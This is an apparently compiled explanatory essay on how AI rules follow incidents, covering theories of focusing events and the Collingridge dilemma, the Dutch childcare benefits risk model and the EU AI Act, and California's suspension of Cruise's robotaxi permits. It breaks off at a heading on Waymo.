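# How AI rules are written after incidents

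## How a harm from a deployed AI system becomes a rule

Governments often make rules about artificial intelligence (AI) after a system already in use has harmed people. For example, several American jurisdictions have used a program named COMPAS to estimate how likely a convicted person is to reoffend. Critics said it linked high risk scores to membership of an ethnic minority, and the press and academic journals took up the accusation. In April 2021 the European Commission, which proposes laws for the European Union (EU), published a draft Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) that placed extra duties on a list of "high-risk" uses, including the assessment of criminal risk. Lupo (2023), in *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, considers it plausible that the COMPAS controversy helped put criminal risk assessment on the list, but could not measure its influence.

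An AI incident is an event in which a deployed or tested AI system causes harm, or nearly does. Lupo uses an inclusive definition of this kind to learn from as many cases as possible. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses "incident" only for events that led to actual harm and classes near misses as "hazards". If a law adopts this narrower definition, a company required to report incidents does not have to report near misses.

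The OECD definition is otherwise broad. It covers injury to health (including mental health), disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or the laws that protect them, and harm to property, communities or the environment. It includes harms to which the AI system contributed only indirectly and harms from deliberate misuse, such as the fraud that opens the OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, in which a fake Brad Pitt contacted a woman.

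A manifested risk is one that has already caused harm, rather than one that someone has only predicted. The developer of an AI system builds it, and the deployer puts it to use with the public, customers or staff. In the COMPAS case, a company developed the system and the justice authorities deployed it, though one firm can do both. Rules often treat developers and deployers differently. The Commission's 2021 draft, which called them "providers" and "users", required providers of high-risk systems to manage quality and write technical documentation, and gave users lighter obligations.

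### From the harm to public attention

The path from harm to rule has seven steps. The harm occurs, someone detects it, someone attributes it to the AI system, and the public or politicians start to pay attention. Then an authority chooses an instrument, officials or legislators draft a text, and someone enforces it. Real cases may skip steps or return to earlier ones (a regulator may act before the press reports the harm), so the sequence is mainly useful for identifying where a case can stall.

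Ideally, the process ends at the start because a developer finds the fault in testing, before it harms anyone. However, *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), argues that the most serious risks of advanced systems often appear only after deployment, and that even developers keep finding behaviour they did not expect.

Harms from deployed AI systems can be hard to detect. A person may never learn that a computer scored and rejected their application. Companies hold most of the information about how their systems behave in use, and policymakers cannot see it. Stanford HAI compares this with social media, where platforms had no duty to monitor or report harms and governments noticed little until there was a mental health crisis.

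Outsiders have tried to fill the gap with public databases, but these depend heavily on journalists, so they will mostly miss harms that no reporter wrote about. As of early 2025, the OECD's incident monitor found its cases by scanning reputable news outlets (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, 2025). Lupo examined three other collections, including the AI Incident Database, which had 2,052 reports from 2017 to 2022. All three also relied on media coverage, which members of the public submitted and the organisers checked. Lupo rates their quality as moderate because volunteers choose what to enter and the organisers are not accountable to anyone outside.

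Next, someone has to show that the AI system had a part in the harm. Accident researchers explain why this is difficult with the psychologist James Reason's well-known "Swiss cheese" model. Every organisation has several layers of defence, such as equipment, training, supervision and staffing, and each layer has shifting holes. An accident happens when the holes line up. In aviation that might mean a tired pilot, a badly matched crew and a short-staffed control tower, all on the same day. With an AI system it might mean a model with a known error rate, a deployer who used it for something else, and an employee with no time to check the output. Each party can then truthfully blame the others. Lupo, drawing on research into road and air safety, describes this "blame game" as a major obstacle to prevention, because it distorts the information people give and hides how the causes combined. Trade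 secrets add to the difficulty because they may prevent outsiders from inspecting the system at all.

Of the steps from harm to rule, attention has the best-known theory. *After Disaster*, by the political scientist Birkland (1997), defines a focusing event as a sudden calamity that makes citizens and policymakers notice a problem and often press for a solution. It compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and concludes that different kinds of disaster produce different kinds of politics. The damage from the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill off Alaska was plainly visible, and public outrage broke a deadlock that had held up oil-spill legislation in Congress for fourteen years. The 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had less concrete results. Its effects were intangible, with zero projected deaths from the radiation according to *Social Control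 of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review. Americans had also already taken sides on nuclear power.

Two lessons from this comparison seem to apply to AI. The first is that it helps to have a proposal ready, since the fight over oil-spill legislation was already old when the Exxon Valdez ran aground and the spill added pressure. The second is that visibility matters. A biased risk score leaves nothing to photograph, and its victims are scattered and may not know of one another, so such harms can build up for years without a single focusing event.

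### Choosing an instrument, drafting the text, enforcing it

An authority that decides to act has roughly six instruments.

- It can enforce existing law. A data-protection or consumer authority investigates a company and fines it under powers it already holds. Nobody has to draft anything, so this can be quick, but the old law has to cover the harm.
- It can reinterpret an old statute, by declaring that words written for an earlier technology also apply to the new one. A court may disagree.
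- Where a company needs a permit to operate, the authority can suspend the permit or attach conditions. That can take a dangerous system out of use quickly. It binds no other company.
- A legislature can pass a new statute, which can reach every developer or deployer of a certain kind and also change who supervises them. After the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, the United Kingdom moved offshore safety from its Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive, so that the body in charge of safety would not also have production targets on its mind.
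- It can ban a practice outright.
- It can require reports, so that developers or deployers must tell an authority about certain incidents. This repairs nothing by itself. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a paper of 2025, lists what the information is good for: preventing a repeat, spotting new risks, checking whether safety measures work, and helping insurers to set a price.

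Authorities can combine risk regulation, liability and bans, and the choice among them is less technical than it looks. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), the law professor Kaminski finds that lawmakers in the United States and the EU have been converging on risk regulation, and is wary of the trend. Risk regulation makes companies assess and reduce a system's risks, with tools such as impact assessments and audits. Lawmakers who use it usually assume that people will use the technology despite its harms. It works best on harms that can be counted, and it typically doesn't compensate people who have already been injured. Lawsuits can compensate them and also show companies, over time, what their mistakes cost, but AI arguably strains traditional liability law. Lawmakers who consider a ban start from the possibility that nobody should use the system at all.

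A case can also end with guidelines that have no legal force. Lupo analysed 108 documents on AI ethics from public and private bodies. None provided for an organised way of investigating incidents, and only three mentioned investigation as a source of data. Guidelines are quick to write and easy to revise, which helps when a technology changes fast. Critics say companies can use them to stave off binding law, a tactic known as "ethics washing".

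Drafting can fail because the drafters do not know enough. The people who understand a complex technology best usually work for the firms that sell it, and regulators who depend on those firms for knowledge may end up serving them, which scholars call regulatory capture. Drafters also have little time if they want to act while the public is paying attention, and people disagree about whether writing laws in a crisis makes them worse.

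Once a rule is written, a regulator has to enforce it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* divides the capacity to control a risk into technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. A new statute supplies the legal authority, but the regulator still has to hire engineers, and political support may have faded by the time the first investigation opens. Detection also becomes a problem again, because a regulator cannot punish a violation it never hears about. The Commission's 2021 draft tried to address this by requiring providers to report serious incidents as soon as they knew of them, so that national authorities could investigate and pass what they learned to the Commission.

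### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

All of this takes time, and David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that technology becomes harder to control as time passes. While a technology is young, it would be easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. This is because firms have invested in the technology and customers have arranged their lives around it, so both will resist a change.

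Incidents supply the knowledge that was missing at the start, but only after control has become difficult. A focusing event may make control easier for a while, since public anger can outweigh resistance from firms and customers who want no change. That would explain why so much depends on what an authority manages to do in the months after a harm becomes public.

Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless, and advised people to prefer decisions they can correct later. He recommended keeping several technical options open, so that nobody depends on a single one, and choosing systems that tolerate mistakes. Many small units are easier to change than a few huge ones that need specialised infrastructure. Genus and Stirling complain that the many scholars who cite the dilemma rarely engage with the rest of his argument.

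*Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that the dilemma is real but does not make control impossible. Industrial countries cleaned up cars only after millions of dirty ones were on the road, but regulation did catch up. Control worked best where the technology was new but the way it did harm was familiar (a new engine still emits known gases), or where precaution was part of the equipment and the daily routine, as in nuclear power and civil aviation. The harder cases include risks that depend heavily on how people respond to an innovation, and technologies whose capabilities are diffuse and weakly defined. General-purpose AI seems to fit both descriptions. Late control is also good enough only if the damage done in the meantime can be reversed, a condition the paper attaches to its positive findings about the environment.

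The pacing problem is the gap that opens when technology changes faster than the law about it. The book *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) argues that science and technology have sped up while legal and ethical oversight has slowed down. In the introduction, Andrew Askland uses privacy law as an example. Legislators write rules for a "snapshot" of current information technology, and the technology then changes until the wording no longer fits it.

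*The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) treats Collingridge's dilemma as, in a sense, the pacing problem restated. The two overlap, but either can occur without the other. A technology can develop slowly and still become very hard to change, as the car did. A product may also change every few months without anybody depending on it much, in which case a regulator only has to keep the wording of the rules up to date. AI probably has both problems, and they call for different remedies.

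Kaminski objects to the picture of law racing to catch up with technology, arguing that legal categories also help settle what the technology is taken to be and which of its effects count as harms. For example, companies will produce risk assessments if a legislature treats biased scoring as a risk to manage, but people can sue if it treats the same scoring as discrimination. The objection is a good one, but it doesn't refute Askland's narrower point that a legal definition can go out of date.

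### What happened with cars and aircraft

Cars went through the whole sequence slowly. They had been killing people since the late nineteenth century, and by 1966, Lupo writes, about 50,000 people a year were dying on American roads. Until then the prevailing approach, "auto-safety", was to prevent injuries by preventing crashes, through engineering (better roads, reliable brakes and steering), educating drivers and pedestrians, and enforcing the rules of the road. From the late 1960s a different approach spread, called "crashworthiness". Its premise was that some crashes are unavoidable, so manufacturers should build cars that people can survive crashing in, with seat belts and later airbags.

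The new approach moved much of the responsibility from the driver to the manufacturer, which for AI would mean from the user to the developer. The change came when the car was already deeply entrenched, which counts against the most pessimistic reading of Collingridge. But it left the car in place, and seat belts required little change in a country already organized around driving.

Aviation regulators learned from accidents more methodically. Analysis of seven accidents that killed 1,460 people between 1976 and 2001 led the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, to set language requirements for pilots and air traffic controllers. Its 2008 programme used a six-level scale, with level 4 as the intended minimum for international flights, and gave member states until 5 March 2011 to comply.

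Airlines had their own reasons to accept rules like this. Lupo notes that their profits are closely tied to safety, whereas insurance shields shipping companies from much of the cost of a disaster at sea. Lupo thinks AI companies may come to resemble airlines, since incidents can hurt their profits too. That seems optimistic for harms to people who are not customers, such as the defendants whom COMPAS scored. Lupo also chose industries in which rules followed accidents, so we can't use this history to estimate how often accidents lead to no new rules.

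Thirty-five years passed between the first of the seven air accidents and the 2011 deadline for the language rules. The rules still fitted the problem because pilots and controllers still had to understand each other over the radio. A rule about a particular AI model would have been out of date after that long.

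## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the rules on government algorithms

During the 2010s the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered them to repay money they had already spent on childcare. From 2013 it used a self-learning risk model to choose some of the claims it checked, and the model gave higher risk scores to people who were not Dutch citizens. The scandal brought down the government in January 2021, and campaigners often cite it as a reason to regulate AI. Rules about algorithms would have prevented only part of the harm, because the debts came from a harsh repayment rule that officials applied by hand, including to many parents whom the model never selected.

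### How the model selected claims

The Netherlands has paid a childcare allowance since 2005. When Amnesty International published *Xenophobic Machines* in 2021, the allowance covered up to 96% of the cost of childcare for families on low incomes and a third for those on high incomes. The tax authority's benefits department pays the allowance in advance and calculates the exact entitlement later, so parents may have to return some of it.

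From April 2013 to November 2019 the department ran the model every month, before it paid out childcare and housing benefits. The finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën) described the steps in a letter to parliament of 26 November 2021, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*. Staff gave the model thousands of past claims that colleagues had judged correct or incorrect. From these it calculated which indicators, such as a low income or a long distance between home and daycare, went together with errors. It then gave each pending claim a score from 0 to 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% of claims scored below 0.2. The department passed as many of the highest-scoring claims to its staff as they had time for. The staff requested documents and decided what the family should get, without seeing the score or the reason for the selection.

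Being selected could hurt a family even if its claim was correct. New applicants waited one to several months for their first payment. Amnesty describes the immediate effect as a suspension of benefits, but according to the ministry, people with an existing claim kept receiving their old amount and waited only for the increase they had requested.

One indicator was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and a "no" raised the score. Someone with both Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. The ministry said it included the indicator because the press had exposed a Bulgarian gang in 2013 that collected Dutch benefits with fake addresses, and because staff had found that foreign applicants made more mistakes. The indicator lost influence as the model received more examples of correct claims from foreigners. The department dropped it for childcare claims in October 2018 and for housing claims after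 April 2019.

The government's April 2022 *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* compared all claimants with those whom the model selected and staff then checked. The childcare figures are averages over several years, except in the last row.

| | Selected claimants | All claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch citizens | 79% | 96% |
| Applicant's yearly income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
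| Median years since receiving a citizen service number | 2 | 28 |

Part of the gap has an innocent explanation, since poorer families receive larger benefits and so risk larger overpayments. Nobody can say how much citizenship contributed on its own, because the indicators interacted and their weights changed from month to month. Deleting the citizenship question would not have been enough, as the last row shows. The state issues the number to immigrants when they register, and the department used its age as an indicator of how long someone had lived in the country.

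The training examples were also flawed. According to a second letter, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021) of 8 December, some of the first examples came from a register of suspected fraud. Staff also kept a watch list of people whose every claim they reviewed by hand, and the results went back into the model. At the time, staff read the law so strictly that one missing document could make a whole claim "incorrect", so the model probably learned, in part, to find people who had trouble with paperwork.

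### The "all or nothing" rule

If staff found an error, such as a missing signature or a small shortfall in the parents' own contribution, they reclaimed the allowance for the whole year. A family that had received €12,000 and still owed its daycare €200 could have to repay all €12,000. Poorer families had received more, so they generally had to repay more.

No statute required the department to set the allowance to zero for parents who had not paid their contribution. *Unprecedented injustice* (*Ongekend onrecht*, 2020), the report of an inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, traces the rule to 2009, when the department asked the government's lawyer whether it could do this. The lawyer thought each case needed its own assessment and saw room for a partial reduction, but called the strict option "arguable". The department chose the strict option and later extended it to administrative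 errors. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld the rule, and officials took its rulings to mean that they had no other choice. The law also had no hardship clause for extreme cases. The Council's advisory arm had recommended one in 2004, but the cabinet refused because it wanted the benefits system to work like a machine.

Officials then made the debts harder to repay. They denied a personal repayment plan to any parent they considered guilty of malice or gross negligence. According to Amnesty International, officials applied this label by default, without checking, to parents already flagged as fraudsters who owed more than €3,000. Parents who were denied a plan had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments. On a debt of €12,000, that is €500 a month, or 40% of the average income of the people the model selected. Parents who could not pay might lose their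 car or home.

The department also had a financial reason to be strict. In 2013 it received €25 million for extra checks, on the understanding that it would recoup that sum every year by awarding fewer benefits incorrectly. That year the tax authority also set up a team to pursue the organisers of large-scale fraud. If the team suspected a childcare agency, the department could stop the benefits of all the parents who used it before investigating any of them. Officials assumed that about 80% of these parents were in the wrong, but the inquiry found no data to support this figure.

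Officials also used nationality in this manual work. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. They identified these applicants with a database query, without using the risk model.

### How much of the harm came from the model

The ministry told parliament in December 2021 that the group investigations had not used the model. Four months later, a government analysis found that the department had added risk scores to the files of a screening team that helped decide when to open such investigations. So the model and the investigations were not fully separate, although it is unclear whether the scores changed any decision.

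A follow-up study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (December 2024), found that the model had selected more than 80,000 people, mostly for housing benefit, and that the government had recognised about 5,500 of them as victims of the scandal. The government had already compensated 19,000 parents by mid-2021, which suggests that the model had selected only a minority of the recognised victims.

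The study then tested whether staff were harsher on claims the model had selected. It compared 1,200 of these with 1,200 that the department had chosen in other ways, for example because the benefit exceeded a set amount. Staff had telephoned the claimant or a third party in 140 of the model's cases and 83 of the others. When childcare claimants did not fully answer a request for documents, staff sent a reminder in 71 of 221 model cases and 14 of 197 comparison cases. If anything, staff treated the model's cases slightly better. Department employees coded the files, but two outside professors checked the design and results. The comparison group for housing benefit turned out to be unsuitable.

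This does not show that the model worked well. It selected poor, single and foreign claimants for a harsh procedure far more often than others, and the researchers deliberately did not judge whether it had selected the right people. Staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of the selected claims, but that does not establish that the model was accurate, because under "all or nothing" a trivial mistake could be enough.

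### How the scandal came out

Parliament was already discussing a motion about parents at one agency, De Appelbloesem, in 2010 and 2011. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published a report on 232 families whose benefits the department had stopped as a group. Ministers and senior officials treated the case as isolated. When MPs asked whether parents had suffered unnecessarily, the responsible state secretary said there was no evidence of it. He later called that answer idiotic.

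The parents' lawyer Eva González Pérez, the MPs Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, and reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL were among those who kept pursuing the matter. The public heard of the scandal in 2018. The next state secretary did not understand until June 2019, about ten years after the department adopted the strict rule, that officials had wrongly treated the 2017 families as potential fraudsters. The normal complaints process had revealed little. Only about 3,700 of the nearly 93,000 claims that the model selected led to a formal objection.

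The model was the last part of the scandal to become public. The parliamentary inquiry's remit excluded risk profiles because the Dutch data protection authority was already investigating them. Even after that authority reported in July 2020, the public knew little about how the model worked. The ministry released more than seventy documents about the model in November 2021, after Amnesty had published its report and Leijten had demanded them.

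There is no firm count of the victims. DutchNews (2021) put the number of people labelled as fraudsters at 10,000 or more, and some 42,000 parents had come forward by June 2021. The authorities also removed between 2,000 and 3,000 children from families who had received repayment orders, according to DutchNews' *Children of benefit scandal parents still pay the price* (2025). A special committee spoke with 35 children and 61 parents who had volunteered, and concluded that the scandal had played a crucial part in the removals.

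### Fines, a resignation and compensation

In October 2019 the Council of State reversed its position on "all or nothing", and from 25 December a decree let the department reclaim only the part of the allowance to which parents had not been entitled. This was the most important correction, and it came before the political crisis and did not concern algorithms.

In July 2020, the data protection authority found that the department had broken existing privacy law by using nationality in the risk model, because less intrusive means were available, and by using it to look for organised fraud. The department permanently shut down the model that month because it did not comply with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The department had also kept records of second nationalities that it should have deleted in 2014. More than 1.4 million people were still in these records in May 2018,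 according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). These records are probably why people often say that the model penalised dual nationals, which it did not do directly.

In late 2021, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) fined the finance minister €2.75 million. In April 2022 the authority imposed another fine of €3.7 million, a record at the time, for a blacklist of 270,000 suspected fraudsters, as the Associated Press' *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reported. Both fines came out of public money, so they can't have deterred anyone the way a fine deters a company.

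The inquiry published its report in December 2020 and blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The cabinet promised every wrongly accused parent at least €30,000 just before it resigned in January 2021. Prime Minister Mark Rutte stayed on as caretaker and later formed the next government.

The state is still compensating parents. It had completed nearly all the individual assessments by the end of 2025, according to the official progress report *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). Most of the remaining work is compensation for further damage, such as illness. Four out of five parents take these claims to a foundation, SGH, which listens to their story and works out a sum with them. In September 2026 SGH was completing about 300 cases a month and needed to reach 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging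 dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). A month later the government expected to miss its target of finishing by the end of 2027, and each year of delay costs about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026). *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (Enneking, 2026) describes a bill the government has sent to parliament that sets out clearer steps and deadlines for the support parents get from their municipalities.

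In June 2026 the newspaper *NRC* found that the ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and the extra cases delayed help for the real victims. The ministry will not ask for the money back, as Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reported. The flat minimum was in a way the old rule in reverse, since a parent received either €30,000 or nothing, however small the original loss.

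### The algorithm register and the impact assessments

Amnesty International had asked for a public register of government algorithms and for a compulsory, binding human rights assessment of each one. It also wanted to ban the use of nationality in law enforcement risk scores and the use of self-learning algorithms in public decisions with serious consequences.

The government opened a register in December 2022 where public bodies describe the algorithms they use, though no statute required them to do so at the time. If fraudsters could use a description of a risk-selection algorithm to avoid detection, an agency may leave out the indicators or not publish the algorithm at all, provided it can justify the decision. Had the register existed in 2013, the benefits department could have argued for this exception for its model. Outsiders would then have known at most that the model existed, not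 that it used citizenship as an indicator.

The impact assessment made less progress in Dutch law. The government already had a suitable questionnaire, the Impact Assessment for Human Rights and Algorithms, and in 2022 the House of Representatives passed a motion asking it to make such an assessment compulsory before algorithms are used to evaluate people or help make decisions about them. Motions do not bind a Dutch government, and ministers promoted the questionnaire without writing it into a statute. The benefits department adopted it, but when it later tested a new model (not self-learning) for selecting housing benefit claims, officials argued for a second trial partly because they needed data to finish the assessment. Some effects only appear in use, but parliament had asked for the assessment to be done beforehand.

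### What the AI Act would have caught

The duty that parliament wanted came from the EU instead. Two parts of the AI Act closely fit the Dutch case. The Act classifies as high-risk the AI systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Article 27 requires public bodies to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they start using most high-risk systems, although the EU has since postponed the high-risk duties. The assessment must describe how the body will use the system, which groups it may affect, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what the body will do if harm occurs.

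It is hard to establish how far the scandal influenced these provisions. The Commission's draft of April 2021, published three months after the Dutch cabinet fell, already listed public benefits. The Commission had been preparing the draft for much longer, so the resignation probably came too late to explain this, though the data protection authority's 2020 findings could have contributed. The case for influence on Article 27 is stronger. The Commission's draft contained no impact assessment, and the European Parliament added one in 2023, after Amnesty had called for it using the Dutch model as its example. But this sequence does not prove causation, and many groups had been asking for impact assessments for other reasons.

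If the Act had applied in 2013, its high-risk list would probably have covered the model. This would have been disputed, because the ministry has always stressed that the model only picked claims for staff to check, and the Act exempts some systems that merely prepare a human assessment. But the exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and scoring claimants by income, household and citizenship is profiling. The department had built the model itself, so it would have had the duties of both developer and deployer. It would have had to examine the training examples for bias and make sure that the people overseeing the model could interpret its output, which staff could hardly have done because they saw neither the score nor the reasons for it.

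Article 27 looks weaker. It would have made the department ask which groups the model might harm, but the department would also have written the answer. The department would have had to send the results to a supervisory authority, but would not have needed that authority's approval. It had faced a similar exercise in 2013, when the deputy ombudsman questioned the citizenship indicator. After hearing the department's explanation, the deputy ombudsman concluded that the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in practice. The department kept the indicator for five more years. The GDPR has required an impact assessment for risky uses of personal data since May 2018, but the department adopted one for this model only in March 2021, eight months after permanently shutting it down.

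Neither provision would have changed the "all or nothing" rule. They also wouldn't have helped parents whom officials selected because their benefit exceeded a set amount, since a simple threshold like that isn't AI.

Australia's Robodebt scheme caused harm using simple arithmetic. From the mid-2010s the government took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and was unemployed in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and would receive a debt notice for seeming to hide earnings while claiming benefits. Amnesty International Australia's *Amnesty report finds automated risk profiling systems breach human rights* describes the result as erroneous debts for people who were already disadvantaged.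 A rule like the AI Act would almost certainly not cover such a scheme, because the Act applies to systems that infer how to produce their output, not those that only carry out rules written by people. The Dutch benefits department uses a much broader definition. The Ministerie van Financiën explained in its December 2021 letter that the department counts any calculation rule that takes steps towards a set result as an algorithm. A law with that definition would cover Robodebt and the Dutch selection by benefit amount.

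## Robotaxi incidents in California and the power to suspend a permit

A company needs permits from two state agencies to carry paying passengers in driverless cars, or robotaxis, in California. The Dutch benefits department needed no permit to run its risk model, so there was none to withdraw when parents complained. In October 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. The suspension was partly for information that Cruise had failed to give officials. In November 2026 the state barred the driverless cars of Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, from freeways because they kept driving into roadworks, though they had not hit anyone in the closed lanes.

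### Who controls what

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether and where a driverless car may use public roads. It issues separate permits for testing with a human safety driver, for testing without one, and for "deployment", meaning service to the public. According to a background paper from the California State Assembly, 36 companies have a permit to test with a safety driver, six have a permit to test without one, and only Waymo has a deployment permit.

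The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) controls the taxi business. A company needs the commission's permission to charge fares, and the commission also reviews its plan for keeping passengers safe. This can add months to an expansion. On 21 November 2025, the DMV enlarged Waymo's operating area to include places such as San Diego and Sacramento. In *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), Waymo then asked the commission to approve a new passenger safety plan. The CPUC (2026) approved it on 14 August 2026, almost nine months after the DMV's decision. However, San Francisco's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) described the two agencies' powers as overlapping, and noted that the city had asked the commission to set safety requirements before it let robotaxis expand.

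The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the federal agency that handles vehicle defects across the country. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, and NHTSA does not approve new cars before they go on sale. It investigates possible defects and can force a recall. It does not decide who may run a taxi service in San Francisco, and the DMV's authority applies only in California.

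### The Cruise crash

At about 9.30 pm on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing at Fifth and Market streets against a red light, knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, and fled. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. According to Local News Matters (2024), it did not detect her underneath it and tried to pull over, dragging her more than 20 feet (6 metres). Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor collision because it clears the lane, but here the car should have stayed where it was. Most human drivers would have got out to look.

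Cruise then gave officials an incomplete account. Managers left out important details when they briefed NHTSA, according to E&E News' *Cruise pays fine, avoids criminal case for automated vehicle accident*, and the company's written crash report also omitted the dragging. The California DMV (2023) said in its suspension order that the video Cruise showed it on 3 October ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the second movement from another government agency. Cruise replied that it had shown the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate later found that staff had tried to play the full video in several meetings over a poor internet connection, and had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

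On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits with immediate effect. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) explains that the department can do this when there is "an unreasonable risk to public safety", and that a suspension has no set length. Auto Dealer Today's *California DMV Suspends Cruise Permits* (2023) lists two grounds: the cars' performance showed they were not safe for public use, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test its cars with a safety driver. Other authorities took another year to finish their work on the case.

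| Date | Who acted | Measure | What it concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | DMV | Suspended two permits | Driving and disclosure |
| November 2023 | Cruise, through NHTSA's recall process | Changed the software of 950 cars so that they would stay put after such a crash | Driving |
| June 2024 | Utilities commission | $112,500 penalty | Disclosure |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million fine | Disclosure |
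| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year agreement | Disclosure |

The agreement in the last row defers prosecution, so Cruise avoids a trial if it keeps to the terms. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes the charge as providing a false record to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation.

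The fines came to a little over $2.1 million, all for withholding information. Cruise paid no fine for running over the woman or dragging her. False reporting was probably much easier to prove. NHTSA had told companies what a crash report must contain, but no comparable rule covered what a car should do with a person underneath it. Officials also depended on Cruise's own cameras and logs to find out what had happened, so they had little basis for judging its cars' driving if they could not trust its reports.

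It is unclear whether the DMV would have suspended Cruise if the company had been open from the start. The department listed the cars' driving as a separate ground for the suspension, and in August 2023, after other collisions, it had already asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet. The suspension did Cruise far more damage than the fines. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise's leaders left and the company cut about a quarter of its workforce. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

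### The rules that followed

The DMV suspended Cruise 22 days after the crash. New rules took much longer, and they mostly dealt with other problems.

California's traffic law applied to drivers, so a police officer who stopped a driverless robotaxi for an illegal turn had nobody to cite. Assembly Bill 1777, introduced three months after the Cruise crash and signed in September 2024, lets police send the manufacturer a "notice of noncompliance" instead, under a provision that took effect on 1 July 2026. The statute sets no fine for a notice, so its effect depends on what the DMV does with the manufacturer's permit.

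The bill also responded to complaints from San Francisco's fire department that robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews. Emergency officials can now declare a temporary no-go zone electronically, and a robotaxi company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A company that ignores the zone risks having its permit restricted or suspended.

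The DMV included these duties in a wider revision of its regulations. It published a draft in April 2025, took a second round of comments until 18 December, and approved the final text on 28 April 2026, two and a half years after the Cruise crash. The new regulations set standards for the remote staff who help the cars and require companies to report more data. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that a manufacturer of ordinary-sized vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply for deployment. For heavy vehicles, the requirement is 500,000 miles in each phase.

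The regulations tightened some rules, but they also allowed driverless heavy trucks, which California had kept off its roads. The head of the industry's trade association welcomed the regulations as a "clear, workable path". Neither the notices nor the no-go zones would have stopped the Cruise car from dragging the pedestrian. The software recall of November 2023 addressed that problem, but only in Cruise's own cars.

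The main federal rule predates the crash. In June 2021, NHTSA issued a Standing General Order requiring companies to report crashes involving automated driving. They had to report a serious crash within one day, update the report after ten days, and list minor crashes monthly. Cruise violated this order. NHTSA has amended it three times, in August 2021, April 2023 and April 2025. The 2025 version, in force since 16 June, gives companies five days to report serious crashes and no longer requires reports of minor crashes with property damage of $1,000 or less. NHTSA thus loosened the reporting requirements after the Cruise case, as part of a federal policy of reducing burdens on the industry. The longer deadline may well make reports more accurate, but officials will wait longer for a written account.

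Reports filed under the order still lead to investigations. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 28 January, and its *ODI Resume* (2026) says a report under the order prompted it. But the order covers only crashes, so it does not require a company to report when a car drives through a row of cones and hits nothing.

### Waymo in closed freeway lanes

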